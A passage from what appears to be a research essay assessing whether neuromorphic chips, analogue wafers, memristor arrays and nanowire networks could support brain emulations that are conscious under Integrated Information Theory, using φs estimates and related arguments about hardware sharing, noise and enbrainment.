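Storing synapses as numbers in memory is a smaller departure from the brain. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) reports that TrueNorth's synapses cannot learn. The stored weights therefore affect the arithmetic circuit while a network runs, but the circuit does not affect them. A complex could not include the weights, though they could still act as background conditions.

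Address-event routing changes the causal structure more. A simulated connection between two neurons consists of an address in memory and has no wire of its own. The wires that carry one neuron's packets also carry packets from many others, so damage to one wire may break unrelated connections at the same time.

Sharing can also create influences that the simulated network lacks, because packets from unrelated neurons compete for the same wires. According to the lecture slides, TrueNorth's network may not cope with a sudden burst of spikes. Loihi delivers every spike but slows down when traffic is heavy, according to *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems*. The waiting between time steps hides this delay from the simulated neurons. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) reports that a step takes longer when there is more to do. The extra influence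 therefore exists over microseconds but disappears when an analyst describes the chip one time step at a time.

### What a hub does to φs

A simplified example shows why shared circuits tend to lower φs, though it does not model any real core. Suppose 256 one-bit neurons can affect one another only through a hub of four gates. Each gate reads all the neurons at every step and is equally likely to be on or off if its inputs are random.

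Now cut every connection from the neurons to the hub. The hub's next state was certain before the cut, but afterwards each gate is random, so the probability of the right state falls to 1/16. Under the 2023 formula, the loss on the effect side is

φe(θ) = 1 × log2(1 ÷ 1/16) = 4 ibits

The loss would be the same if the hub served a million neurons.

This cut might not be the one that sets φs, because partitions are compared by the information lost per possible connection cut. The neurons have no direct connections to one another, so the partition can also separate each neuron from all the others without losing more information. It then cuts 256 × 259, or 66,304, of the 67,340 possible connections among the system's 260 units. Any partition with a lower ratio must therefore lose less than 4.07 ibits, and φs for the neurons and hub together cannot be much above 4.

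A few tightly connected gates can have a higher φs than that. For example, the same formula gives a φs of 6 ibits for six gates that each turn on when an odd number of the other five are on. If a core's control circuitry contained such a cluster, and the cluster overlapped with the hub, IIT's exclusion rule would prevent the larger set from being a complex.

The limit of one ibit per gate assumes that random inputs are equally likely to turn a gate on or off. If they would turn it on only once in 1,000 steps, cutting its inputs loses about 10 ibits while the gate is on and about 0.001 while it is off. Cutting a hub of a few bits therefore usually loses only a few ibits, but the definition of φs does not guarantee this.

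A real TrueNorth core does worse than the example over short time steps. While the arithmetic circuit is working on neuron 6, the stored potential of neuron 7 neither affects anything nor is affected by anything. A partition can therefore separate neuron 7 without changing any causes or effects, so any set that includes both neurons has a φs of zero at that moment.

Over a full tick, however, the circuit handles all 256 neurons in turn and can pass on a result for each, so the limit of a few ibits no longer applies. At this time step, the case against the chip rests on IIT's rule that two units may not share parts.

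### Applying the three tests

Nobody has published a φs calculation for any of these chips, so the verdicts here are inferred from the chips' layouts. These verdicts also conflict with Marshall and colleagues' expectation that neuromorphic hardware lacks bottlenecks, because a TrueNorth core sends every update through one circuit.

TrueNorth probably does not form a single large complex of gates, because its cores break up over short time steps and only packets connect one core to another. It is uncertain whether larger groups of gates could form a complex.

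The second test is more conclusive. The arithmetic circuit can belong to only one unit, so at most one neuron in each core, or 4,096 out of a million, could count as a unit. Even those would have to meet IIT's other criteria. The chip therefore cannot match the brain's structure neuron by neuron, so it also fails the third test.

**Loihi 2** fails for the same reasons if each core has only one neuron block. At most one neuron in 8,192 could then be a unit. Hala Point has more of these chips, and so more neurons, but the same problem.

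Loihi can still be a good simulator. *Mapping and Validating a Point Neuron Model on Intel's Neuromorphic Hardware Loihi* (2021) was a first step towards "a close functional replica of the mouse visual cortex" with about 250,000 neurons. Such a replica could be accurate in every respect its makers care about, but under IIT it would not have the mouse's visual experience.

**SpiNNaker 2** is closer to an ordinary computer. Each core is a stored-program machine, so the case against such machines applies to each core. About 1,000 neurons share each processor, and at most one of those neurons could count as a unit. The chip's wiring also has no particular relation to a brain's. Scholze and colleagues call the SpiNNaker design "completely agnostic" about the network it runs, and they use the same chip for image recognition and language models.

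Whole processors could serve as units, as in Tononi and Koch's Internet example, but only if each processor were irreducible. The 117-unit computer was reducible.

The 2025 formula also requires some unpredictability, which is another difficulty for these chips. TrueNorth can make its neurons fire at random, but its random numbers come from a digital circuit whose present state determines its next output. Carney notes that IBM's software simulator corresponds one-to-one with the chip. SpiNNaker 2 also has a generator that draws on physical noise in its timing circuits, but there is only one for the whole chip, and software controls whether it is used.

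### Could the routers be part of larger units?

The best defence of these chips is that an analyst should instead treat each core as one macro unit, including its arithmetic circuit, its router and whatever memory meets the criteria. The shared arithmetic circuit would then be inside a unit, and no other unit would use it. A TrueNorth chip might have 4,096 such units.

This would help with the first test if each core was irreducible, but not with the second, because the units would be cores rather than neurons. IIT also allows each unit only two states, whereas 256 neurons have 2^256 possible firing patterns, so almost everything that distinguished one simulated brain state from another would be lost inside the units.

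An engineer could avoid that by running only one neuron on each core. Copying the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum would then take about 4 million TrueNorth chips. Each neuron could still receive only 256 inputs, far fewer than the 1,000 or more that biological neurons have.

Routers would be a problem even for this design. A packet between distant cores passes through the routers of the cores in between. If each router counts as part of its own core, the analyst has to replace the packets it relays for other cores with noise, as with the shared processor in a simulated brain. Each core would then influence only its immediate neighbours, and every long-range connection in the brain would be missing. This appears to follow from Marshall and colleagues' rules, though they have not published such an analysis of a packet network.

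On SpiNNaker 2, one central router serves all 152 processors, so an analyst would have to treat the whole chip as one unit to absorb the router into it. The machine with 5 million cores would then have about 33,000 units, each linked to six neighbours, instead of some 5 billion simulated neurons.

The defence would work better for a chip that gave each neuron its own core and each long-range connection its own path. Such a chip would not use the address-event routing over shared wires that lets these machines simulate so many connections.

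### Shiller's "enbrainment"

Some people who don't advocate IIT also think the match between a mind and its hardware may matter. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that specific pieces of hardware carry out the major parts of its cognitive algorithm. Each piece must do the same job from moment to moment, without taking on many very different jobs or serving other systems.

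Human brains are fairly enbrained by this standard, because particular circuits keep doing the same kinds of work for the same person. Ordinary computers are not, because their processors switch between unrelated tasks and a piece of data may move between several kinds of memory while a program runs.

Shiller does not base this on IIT or claim that enbrainment is necessary for consciousness. One reason he gives for taking it seriously is the worry that, under a loose enough interpretation, almost any complex object runs every algorithm. Requiring each part of the algorithm to have its own piece of hardware would rule out many such interpretations. He also points to theories on which a person survives only as long as the physical basis of their mental capacities does, which are hard to apply if that basis changes from moment to moment.

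He thinks TrueNorth, Loihi and SpiNNaker have features that promote enbrainment. Their cores keep data in local memory and exchange short messages, so it is easier to leave each core with the same job than to keep moving data around. This is plausible even for SpiNNaker, despite its general-purpose processors. *SpiNNaker2* notes that no operating system moves tasks between cores at runtime.

How enbrained these chips are depends on what counts as a major part of the algorithm. If the parts are large groups of neurons, a core or set of cores can simulate the same group throughout. If the parts are single neurons, TrueNorth is much less enbrained, because one arithmetic circuit updates 256 neurons every millisecond. Shiller accepts that the answer can depend on how the mind's functions are divided.

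Shiller can count these chips as partly enbrained, since enbrainment comes in degrees and the chips keep the same neurons in the same place. Under IIT, keeping neurons in place is not enough, because a neuron without its own hardware cannot be a unit. Economic pressures may also discourage dedicated hardware. Shiller expects large data centres to favour processors that many users can share, and thinks enbrained systems are more likely in robots. A company that hosted brain emulations in a data centre would have the same incentive to share processors, whether or not its customers believed in IIT.

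## Analogue and wafer-scale chips such as BrainScaleS and Neurogrid

TrueNorth's neurons don't meet IIT's requirements because 256 of them share one arithmetic circuit, which updates them one at a time. Analogue neuromorphic chips give each neuron its own circuit, whose voltage changes roughly as a nerve cell's membrane voltage does. This makes them the closest existing hardware to a one-to-one copy of a brain. But the chips still send spikes over shared digital wires, so although the neurons may count as units, most of the connections between them do not.

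### BrainScaleS and Neurogrid

BrainScaleS is a family of chips from Heidelberg University. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) explains that the chips' engineers build a physical circuit that behaves like the model neuron. They do not solve the neuron's equations numerically.

Manufacturers normally saw a finished silicon wafer into separate chips, but the first BrainScaleS system keeps the wafer whole. Each wafer has 384 chips with up to 512 neurons and 113,000 synapses each, according to *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (Müller, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020). That comes to 196,608 neurons and 43 million synapses. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* gives slightly lower totals, and adds that users can merge neuron circuits into larger neurons with about 14,000 synapses each.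 A chip then fits only eight neurons.

The second generation currently consists of single chips. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes one with 512 neuron circuits, each with 256 synapses.

Neurogrid, which Kwabena Boahen's group at Stanford described in 2014, has 16 chips with 65,536 neurons each. Every neuron has its own circuit for the cell body, but neurons share the circuits for synapses and dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's inputs. Neurogrid's billions of synapses are therefore mostly entries in memory.

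| System | Neurons | Synapses | Speed relative to biology | Path of a spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1 wafer | up to 196,608 | 43 million | 1,000 to 10,000 times | digital buses across the wafer |
| BrainScaleS-2 chip | 512 | 131,072 | 1,000 times | one event-handling block, then shared row wires |
| Neurogrid | about 1 million | billions | same speed | packets through a tree of chips |

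At 1,000 synapses per neuron, a BrainScaleS-1 wafer holds about 43,000 neurons, so the brain's 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum would need about 390,000 wafers. Each wafer sits in a module 50 centimetres square and 15 centimetres deep, so the modules alone would fill about 15,000 cubic metres.

### What resembles a brain and what does not

The neuron circuits are the most brain-like part of these chips. Their voltages vary continuously, and they all operate at once without a clock. Each circuit also contains feedback, because its voltage triggers the pulse that resets that voltage. BrainScaleS neurons have a second feedback loop, called adaptation, in which recent firing makes a neuron harder to excite.

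Users can disable spiking, adaptation and the leak, which turns the circuits into integrators that only add up their inputs. The same chip could therefore contain suitable units in one configuration and lack them in another.

A spike leaves the analogue part of a BrainScaleS-2 chip almost at once:

1. The neuron's voltage crosses the threshold, and the circuit sends out a digital pulse.
2. The event-handling block collects the spikes from all the neurons and directs them to their targets or off the chip.
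3. A driver sends a six-bit label, which identifies the source, along a wire that serves a whole row of synapses.
4. Each synapse in the row compares this label with one in its own memory. If they match, the synapse sends a current pulse to its neuron, with a strength set by a stored weight.

*Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) describes the labels and weights on a prototype. *An Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Hardware System Emulating NMDA- and Calcium-Based Non-Linear Dendrites* (2017) explains that the sources take turns on the row wire. A six-bit label can distinguish 64 sources. Each synapse circuit serves one neuron, so the sharing occurs earlier, in the row wires and the event-handling block.

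A connection on this chip is therefore a match between two numbers, and changing one of them redirects the connection without rewiring. A built-in processor can make such changes during an experiment, as *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019) describes. The processor also controls learning by reading sensors at the synapses and adjusting the weights, which creates a loop from the neurons through the processor and back. If learning is off and the weights stay fixed, the processor is at most a background condition.

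Neurogrid's dendrite circuits form a grid that spreads each incoming current over neighbouring neurons. Neighbours in the cortex often receive similar inputs, so this is a reasonable shortcut for a simulator. But a copy of a particular brain would need to give each neuron its own inputs, which a shared dendrite cannot do.

### Where the network would come apart

Nobody has published a φs calculation for either system, though Marshall and colleagues name BrainScaleS as a practical platform for their planned analysis. The conclusions here are based on the chips' wiring and on IIT's 2026 rules for larger units.

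The neurons have a good chance of counting as units because each has its own capacitor and feedback, but the connections are a problem. Under the no-sharing rule, a row wire can belong to only one neuron's share of the background, so if 64 neurons use it, the analyst has to replace the signals from 63 of them with noise. The event-handling block causes the same problem for the whole chip.

The emulation would therefore probably fail the theory's requirements where a neuron circuit passes its spike to the digital network. Sharing hardware on BrainScaleS eliminates most of the connections and leaves the neurons isolated, whereas on TrueNorth it eliminates most of the neurons as separate units.

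An isolated neuron could still be a tiny complex if its present state influences its next one. Mayner and colleagues calculated the revised φs for a single unit that keeps its state with probability p, and found that it peaks at 0.427 ibits when p is 0.744. No two-state unit can score higher by itself, because the cause side of the formula limits them all equally. In the worst case, a BrainScaleS-1 wafer would contain nearly 200,000 complexes, none with a φs above 0.43.

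Somewhat larger complexes are possible where neuron circuits connect directly. BrainScaleS can use switches to join neighbouring circuits so that they represent the branches of one neuron. Current then flows between them in both directions. The joined circuits might form a complex, but it would correspond to only one neuron.

An engineer could also reserve each row wire for a single source. This would solve the problem in the rows, but it would limit each neuron circuit to 256 sources, and the spikes would still pass through the event-handling block.

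BrainScaleS would therefore fail the first test, because it would have no single large complex. Its emulated neurons might form only separate fragments, or they might be excluded if part of the digital network had a higher φs. Either way, its structure would not match the brain's.

This verdict depends heavily on the no-sharing rule. Over an emulated millisecond, one neuron's spike changes the chance that its targets will fire. An analyst who treated the digital network as an ordinary connection would find a well-connected network of neurons, and might find a large complex. The case against BrainScaleS is therefore weaker than the case against TrueNorth, where the neurons do not have separate circuits.

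### Wafer size and Cerebras

The company Cerebras also builds processors from whole wafers, but they are digital and mainly run artificial neural networks. Its third-generation processor, introduced in 2024, has about 4 trillion transistors and 900,000 cores. Each core has its own memory and exchanges data with its neighbours.

Keeping a wafer whole allows more and shorter wires between its parts, which can remove a bottleneck. Under IIT, the size of the silicon is otherwise irrelevant, since two separate chips with enough wires between them could also form one system.

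A Cerebras wafer simulating 17 billion neurons would have to run about 19,000 on each core. Those neurons would share the core's arithmetic circuits, so at most one could be a unit, as on TrueNorth. Giving each core a single neuron would avoid that problem but limit the wafer to 900,000 neurons. Messages between distant cores would still pass through other cores' routers.

### Running a thousand times faster

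BrainScaleS is fast because its small capacitors charge quickly. Tononi and Koch suggest that a moment of human experience lasts 100 milliseconds. At 1,000 times biological speed, that moment would last 100 microseconds, and an emulated person would live through a day in 86 seconds.

Shortening all of a copy's delays in the same proportion would leave its φs unchanged. The emulation could have the same experiences as the original, but more of them per second.

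The digital parts do not speed up with the neurons. The learning processor on one BrainScaleS-2 prototype runs at 100 megahertz, which gives it only 100 clock cycles per emulated millisecond. If it needs longer to adjust a synapse, the adjustment comes too late in the emulated brain's time.

The links between wafers have a similar limit. Müller and colleagues list 48 one-gigabit Ethernet connections per wafer. If a full wafer ran at 10,000 times biological speed and its neurons fired ten times per emulated second on average, they would produce about 20 billion spikes per second, leaving 2.4 bits of link capacity per spike. Identifying one of the wafer's 196,608 neurons takes 18 bits. At 1,000 times biological speed, there would be 24 bits per spike, just enough to identify the neuron.

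A real network might need less bandwidth between wafers, since not every spike has to leave its wafer. But high speed can create a bottleneck that a slower copy with the same wiring would not have, and that can change where the complexes lie.

### Component mismatch and noise

Transistor mismatch and noise have different consequences under IIT. Mismatch means that transistors designed to be identical come out slightly different, and these differences stay the same from one run to the next. Noise makes the same circuit respond differently when a situation recurs.

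Mismatch changes the transition table without adding unpredictability. Suppose a neuron should fire when at least ten of its 20 inputs are active, but its circuit fires at nine. It will then respond wrongly to all 167,960 patterns with exactly nine active inputs, which make up 16 per cent of all possible patterns. IIT's calculations include these patterns even if they never occur in use.

Engineers reduce mismatch by calibration, measuring each circuit and adjusting its settings until it behaves like the intended neuron. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) describes plans to let the built-in processors do this. Calibration doesn't remove all mismatch, and Müller and colleagues accept that the hardware will always differ somewhat from what the user specified. Their software also lets users exclude faulty components. An excluded neuron cannot be part of a complex if it can no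 longer fire or influence others.

Heat causes some of the noise in analogue circuits. The random voltage it produces on a capacitor is typically about √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. For one picofarad at room temperature, this is 64 microvolts. If the neurons' voltages are spread evenly over the 100 millivolts below the threshold, about one neuron in 1,600 is close enough to the threshold for this noise to determine whether it fires. Other components add noise, so this is a rough lower estimate. It still suggests that an analogue neuron may be more reliable than a biological one.

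Some noise, such as a ripple in the power supply, affects many neurons at once. This shared noise breaks the conditional independence that IIT's formulas assume, unless the analyst includes the source of the noise in the description of the system.

### How much unpredictability a system needs

Under the revised formula of Mayner and colleagues, a perfectly deterministic system scores zero because its present state allows only one next state. A completely random system also scores zero, because its present state makes no next state more likely than any other.

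The six-unit copying ring shows how much predictability can lower φs. Its φs was 1.74 ibits under the 2023 formula. Each unit copied correctly with probability 0.982, so the revised cap is −6 × log2(0.982), or about 0.16 ibits. The ring therefore loses at least nine-tenths of its score with the same wiring.

Too much noise is also harmful. Mayner and colleagues varied a setting called K in another six-unit network, where a higher K makes the units more predictable. The best value was between about 0.775 and about 2.839. Below that range, the network broke into two-unit complexes, and above it, the lack of alternatives limited the network's φs.

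They also found that the best probability for the favoured next state falls as a system grows. This might seem to favour noisy hardware, but the errors of many units combine. If p is the probability of the favoured next state and n the number of two-state units, the revised formula implies

φs ≤ min [ −log2(p), p × n ]

The second limit follows because a present state can raise the probability of a next state above chance by a factor of at most 2^n. If all units err independently and equally often, one can calculate the error rate that makes this ceiling as high as possible:

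| System | Units | Best error rate per step | Ceiling on φs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-unit network | 6 | 1 in 5 | 1.8 ibits |
| BrainScaleS-2 chip | 512 | 1 in 117 | 6.3 ibits |
| BrainScaleS-1 wafer | 196,608 | 1 in 21,000 | 13.8 ibits |
| Brain without cerebellum | 17 billion | 1 in 840 million | 29 ibits |

These figures are ceilings, and a real network with weak links could score far lower. They show that a large system needs very reliable units. If 5 per cent of the updates on a 512-neuron chip went wrong, the ceiling would be about two billionths of an ibit.

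Digital chips have the opposite problem, too little noise. For a chip with 5 billion gates, the best error rate for integrated information would be about one error per gate every 260 million steps. If each gate instead erred once in 10^18 steps, the chip would make five errors a second at one gigahertz. That is more than any manufacturer would tolerate, yet the chip's φs could not exceed seven billionths of an ibit. Analogue chips can more easily have a suitable amount of noise, but they don't necessarily have it.

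The same calculation raises a problem for IIT's account of the brain. Biological neurons err much more often than once in 840 million steps. If all 17 billion were the units of one complex, its φs would be practically zero. IIT's proponents would have to say that the brain's complex has far fewer units, or that its units are groups of neurons that behave much more predictably than single neurons.

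Larger units can be less predictable than their parts, so the low ceiling for digital gates may not apply to a real chip. Mayner and colleagues add, in the version of their argument published in April 2026, that this can happen even when the parts are "nearly deterministic".

### Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem

A different argument against conventional chips concerns how engineers check them. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, prove that if consciousness is "dynamically relevant", AI systems on standard processors cannot be conscious. Something is dynamically relevant if it changes how a system develops over time, compared with a theory that leaves it out. The load in a car's boot changes how the car moves, but the colour of its seats does not. For consciousness, the condition is

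S is conscious ⇒ k_M ≠ k_T

where k_M is the course of events that a theory of consciousness predicts for system S, and k_T is the course that a theory without consciousness predicts.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Engineers simulate a processor's design before manufacture and test the finished chips, in order to rule out or suppress any departure from the specified computation.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant, a conscious AI system would depart from that computation.
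3. AI systems run on such processors, so they are not conscious.

Most of the proof deals with effects below the level of the computation. It assumes that an AI system's computation alone determines whether it is conscious, so effects that never alter the computation cannot make it conscious. This assumption conflicts with IIT, because the grain with the highest φs could be finer than the level at which engineers specify a chip.

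Kleiner and Ludwig think consciousness is dynamically relevant but do not claim to have shown it. Their main reason is that people's reports could not be evidence about consciousness if consciousness made no difference to those reports. They think IIT's philosophy implies dynamical relevance but its mathematics does not. The mathematics takes a physical description of a system and assigns the system an experience, without changing what the system does next. The theorem therefore does not apply to IIT as formulated.

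Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, base their argument on the fact that engineers force the chip to follow a formal specification, not on whether the chip is predictable. Their theorem does not rule out consciousness in deterministic systems. Adding random numbers would not be an easy remedy, because a chip that engineers had checked against a probabilistic specification would still have to follow the specified probabilities, and they doubt that this leaves enough room for consciousness to have an effect. Under the formula of Mayner and colleagues, the same random numbers could raise φs above zero if they came from physical noise within the units.

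The theorem applies only partly to BrainScaleS. Its designers verify it too, and its digital network must follow an exact specification. But they do not require the analogue neurons to follow an exact sequence of states, and they accept deviations that they would treat as faults in a processor. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the analogue neurons could support consciousness, but gives no reason to think that they do.

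### The thermodynamic argument

*Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system must meet certain physical conditions before questions about its life or consciousness make sense. It must take in usable energy, give off entropy, maintain its own organisation, actively preserve information, and respond to noise without falling apart. The paper's main example is a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas in which grains of dust arrange themselves into strings and crystals that dissolve as soon as the power stops.

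They claim that these conditions provide a necessary foundation for IIT. IIT's analysis depends on what a system would do in states it is not in. They argue that physical noise actually pushes a system into such states, while a digital circuit's alternative states remain untested. IIT's definitions do not require a system to enter these states, because the transition table covers states that never arise naturally. Mayner and colleagues do require unpredictability, but for a different reason.

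The argument has little experimental support so far. Hinrichs and colleagues compared two simulated patterns, one driven by heat and one that maintains itself. Two of their three measures differed in the opposite direction from their prediction, and the third barely differed. They conclude that they have not measured the kind of self-maintenance their theory requires. They also describe digital hardware as in equilibrium, which is hard to reconcile with how a running processor constantly turns electrical energy into heat.

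BrainScaleS would meet some of their conditions better than a digital simulation does. A user can pause a digital simulation indefinitely, but the charge on an analogue neuron's capacitor keeps changing. However, the wafer does not maintain itself. An external supply powers it, and its circuits stay intact when somebody unplugs it.

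## Memristor arrays and nanowire networks

On BrainScaleS, each neuron has its own circuit, but the spikes travel over shared digital wires. Memristors could supply the dedicated connections it lacks. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can act as a synapse of adjustable strength. A brain emulation would need both feedback and a chosen pattern of connections. Engineers usually arrange memristors in grids called crossbars, which can hold any pattern of connections but seldom return their outputs to their inputs. Nanowire networks assemble themselves and have feedback throughout, but nobody can choose their connections.

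### How a crossbar works

The engineer Leon Chua defined the memristor in 1971. For practical purposes, a memristor is a resistor whose resistance depends on the history of the voltage or current applied to it (Caravelli, Milano and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems*). In one common type, metal ions drift through an insulator and form a thin conducting filament.

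A crossbar has one set of parallel wires as rows and another as columns, with a memristor at each crossing. Engineers set each memristor's conductance, the inverse of its resistance, in advance. They then apply input voltages to the rows. Each memristor passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up on the wire:

I_j = Σ_i V_i × G_ij

Here V_i is the voltage on row i, G_ij the conductance where row i meets column j, and I_j the total current in column j. With two rows and two columns, and conductances in microsiemens (µS), the sums might be:

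| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 100 µS passes 20 microamps | 20 µS passes 4 microamps |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 50 µS passes 5 microamps | 150 µS passes 15 microamps |
| Total | 25 microamps | 19 microamps |

If a neuron fires when its column carries more than 22 microamps, the first neuron fires and the second does not. A digital chip would get the same answer by fetching four numbers from memory and sending them through an arithmetic circuit. In the crossbar, each synapse is a physical object that acts directly on its target. Removing the memristor between row 2 and column 1 lowers the first column's current to 20 microamps, so the first neuron no longer fires. The second column's current stays the same.

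This arrangement also fits IIT's rule that units may not share parts. Each row wire carries one neuron's signal, each column wire leads to one neuron, and each memristor joins one pair. An analyst could probably count a row and its memristors as the sending neuron's share of the background, and the column as part of the receiving neuron.

### Why most crossbars score zero

Engineers mainly use crossbars to run trained artificial neural networks. Converters turn digital inputs into row voltages, and other converters turn the column currents back into numbers. Digital circuits then apply the neurons' thresholds and pass the results to the next array. Signals move through the layers in only one direction, so the neurons have a φs of zero, as do the units in any one-way chain.

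Adding memristors to a crossbar array does not raise its integrated information, because each one provides another path from a row to a column but none back. In this respect, a stack of crossbars is more like the cerebellum than the cortex. Marshall and colleagues describe the cerebellum's circuits as highly modular and feed-forward.

Many memristors conduct in both directions, so the one-way flow comes largely from the circuits at the edges. Drivers hold each row at its set voltage, and amplifiers hold each column near zero volts. Changes on a column therefore have almost no effect on the rows.

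The same circuits keep the memristors from influencing one another. If a memristor's resistance changes during use, the change affects its own next state but not its neighbours' voltages, so the memristor could be at most a tiny complex by itself. Engineers normally prevent even this by keeping the reading voltages too low to change the resistance.

### Memristive Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network feeds its outputs back into its inputs and, in its standard form, connects every neuron to every other. It works as an associative memory. When the network starts from a damaged pattern, its neurons update until they settle into a stored one.

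The smallest crossbar version has two neurons, A and B. One 100 µS memristor connects row A to column B, another connects row B to column A, and the other two crossings are empty. A neuron that is on puts 0.2 volts on its row, and a neuron turns on if its column carries more than 10 microamps. If return wires let each column drive the row of the same name, each neuron copies the other, and the system has a φs of 2 ibits under the 2023 formula. Without those wires, φs is zero.

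He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Adaptive and Superlinear-Capacity Memristor-based Associative Memory*, built a network of 64 neurons on a chip with 64 × 64 arrays. They stored ten images of handwritten digits, using one neuron per pixel. Each connection used two memristors so that the difference between them could represent a negative weight. When they flipped 10 per cent of the pixels at random, the network restored the images within five updates.

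*A Hardware-aware Hopfield Network with a Nonlinear Memristor Array* (Lee, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 25 neurons that stored all 26 letters of the alphabet. A classical Hopfield network of that size can hold only three or four patterns. The memristors respond to voltage in a strongly nonlinear way, which separates the stored patterns more sharply.

Both networks have feedback, but not all of it runs through memristors. On the chip that He and colleagues built, converters digitise the column currents, a sign function sets each neuron to on or off, and other converters put the new voltages on the rows. The chip also has multiplexers, which normally let several columns share one converter by taking turns. If they do so here, the no-sharing rule removes most of the return paths, just as it removes most of BrainScaleS's connections. In the letter experiment, a PC-controlled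 programmable digital instrument drove the arrays, so the return path was presumably digital too.

The Hopfield design doesn't require this detour. Each neuron could have its own analogue circuit that reads its column and drives its row. Such a network would have a good chance of passing IIT's first two tests, because its neurons and connections would all be separate pieces of hardware in one feedback loop.

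However, a good associative memory can have a low φs even with ideal wiring. IIT asks how strongly the present state points to one particular previous state, and error correction leads many previous states to the same result. Suppose that one update can repair any single wrong pixel. A stored pattern of 64 pixels then has at least 65 possible predecessors, namely itself and the 64 versions with one error. Each has a probability of at most 1/65. If random inputs are equally likely to turn each neuron on or off, the logarithm in the cause formula cannot exceed 64, so

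φs ≤ (1/65) × 64 ≈ 0.98 ibits

This is less than the two-neuron loop has. If a time step were long enough to repair six wrong pixels, the pattern would have about 83 million predecessors, and φs would be below a millionth of an ibit. The limit applies only while the network is in a stored pattern, and other states could have higher φs.

Reliable recall is also a problem under the 2025 formula, which penalises predictability. He and colleagues found that the array recalled their binary patterns almost perfectly despite its analogue errors, because the sign function removes small deviations.

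The second design uses fewer memristors but creates a bottleneck. It sends the signals of 64 visible neurons through a hidden layer of 16 and back, which takes half as many connections. By the same reasoning as for the four-gate hub, φs for the whole network could hardly exceed 20 ibits, and adding visible neurons would not raise that limit.

### Networks that assemble themselves

Researchers typically make a nanowire network by scattering coated silver wires over a surface. Wherever two wires cross, they create a junction that works as a memristor. A voltage drives silver ions through the coating, where they form a filament that dissolves after the voltage stops. Each junction's memory therefore lasts milliseconds to seconds. One early device had more than a billion junctions.

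A change at one junction in such a network redistributes the voltage over the others, because no driver or amplifier holds the wires inside the network at fixed voltages. For example, if two equal junctions in series have one volt across them, each gets half a volt. If the resistance of the first junction halves, its share falls to 0.33 volts and the second junction's rises to 0.67. The higher voltage makes the second junction's filament grow faster, and as its resistance falls, voltage shifts back to the first. The two junctions influence each other without converters, a clock or digital control.

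Caravelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers converted images of handwritten digits into voltage pulses and sent them through a nanowire network. The voltages at the output electrodes differed enough from digit to digit for an external classifier to tell the digits apart. In this approach, called reservoir computing, the network transforms the signals and only the external readout needs training. The network has feedback, but the classifier's success provides little information about φs, since a circuit without feedback can also separate images.

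Nanowire networks have some advantages on IIT's first test, which is whether the hardware forms a large complex. An analyst could treat each junction as a unit that is on when a filament bridges it and off otherwise. Filament growth is partly random, which provides some of the unpredictability that the 2025 formula requires. But the junctions influence one another by redistributing voltage, which happens only while current flows. With the power off, filaments still dissolve, but this doesn't affect other junctions.

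The strength of the feedback also matters. Caravelli and colleagues report that strong driving can push a network into a regime dominated by large avalanches, in which one junction switches and sets off many others. If nearly all the junctions switched together, the network would have few distinct states. Marshall and colleagues give a similar explanation for the loss of consciousness in seizures, when neurons across large regions fire in synchrony.

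Avalanches also make φs hard to define. If an avalanche finishes within a single time step, the junctions' new states will lack the conditional independence that IIT's formulas assume. A shorter step could avoid this, but might be too short for the slower filaments to change much.

Barrett and Mediano's objection to descriptions with memory also applies here. A junction with a half-grown filament will probably switch on sooner than one with no filament, although both are off. An analyst would therefore have to include the filament's length, which IIT's two-state units can represent only approximately.

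### Estimates of integrated information

There seems to be no published value of φs or Φ for a memristor array or a nanowire network. *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (Ulhaq, 2024) proposes a framework that links neuromorphic hardware to IIT, but the measurements it discusses come from human brain recordings and fruit flies. Its formula for Φ adds up values over partitions, whereas IIT uses the partition that makes the least difference, so the formula would give a substitute for IIT's Φ.

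Hinrichs and colleagues define a quantity called Φ_closure, which is not IIT's Φ despite the shared symbol. It compares how well a system's own past predicts its future with how well outside influences do, and does not test the effect of cutting connections between the system's parts. A high value would therefore not show that a device formed a complex.

Marshall and colleagues expect transition tables to be easier to obtain for artificial systems than for brains, because an analyst can derive them from the hardware's design. This works for a crossbar with known conductances. A nanowire network has no blueprint, so the analyst would first have to map it, as a neuroscientist maps a brain. *Nanowire networks' interconnection graphs from their photomicrographs* (2026) addresses part of that task by using microscope images to work out which wires connect.

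### Matching a particular brain

Feedback alone does not give a system a rich cause-effect structure, let alone the right one, as the six-unit copying ring shows. To emulate a particular person, a network would also need to reproduce the connections in that person's brain.

A nanowire network has no neuron circuits, so it fails the second test unless something else in it can serve as neurons. Researchers sometimes treat the electrodes as neurons and the paths between them as synapses. But the paths run through the same tangle of wires, and stimulating one pair of electrodes can change the conductance between others. Under IIT's no-sharing rule, the tangle could carry the signals of only one of those neurons.

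Treating the wires themselves as neurons would not work well either, because a plain junction lets each wire affect the other, whereas a chemical synapse carries signals mainly one way. Even if the wires touched in the right places, the network would have the wrong causal directions.

A nanowire network that forms at random will almost never have its junctions in the right places to match a given map of neural connections. Among 20 wires there are 190 possible junctions. If each is equally likely to be present or absent, and any wire can stand for any neuron, it would take about 6 × 10^38 networks on average to get a match.

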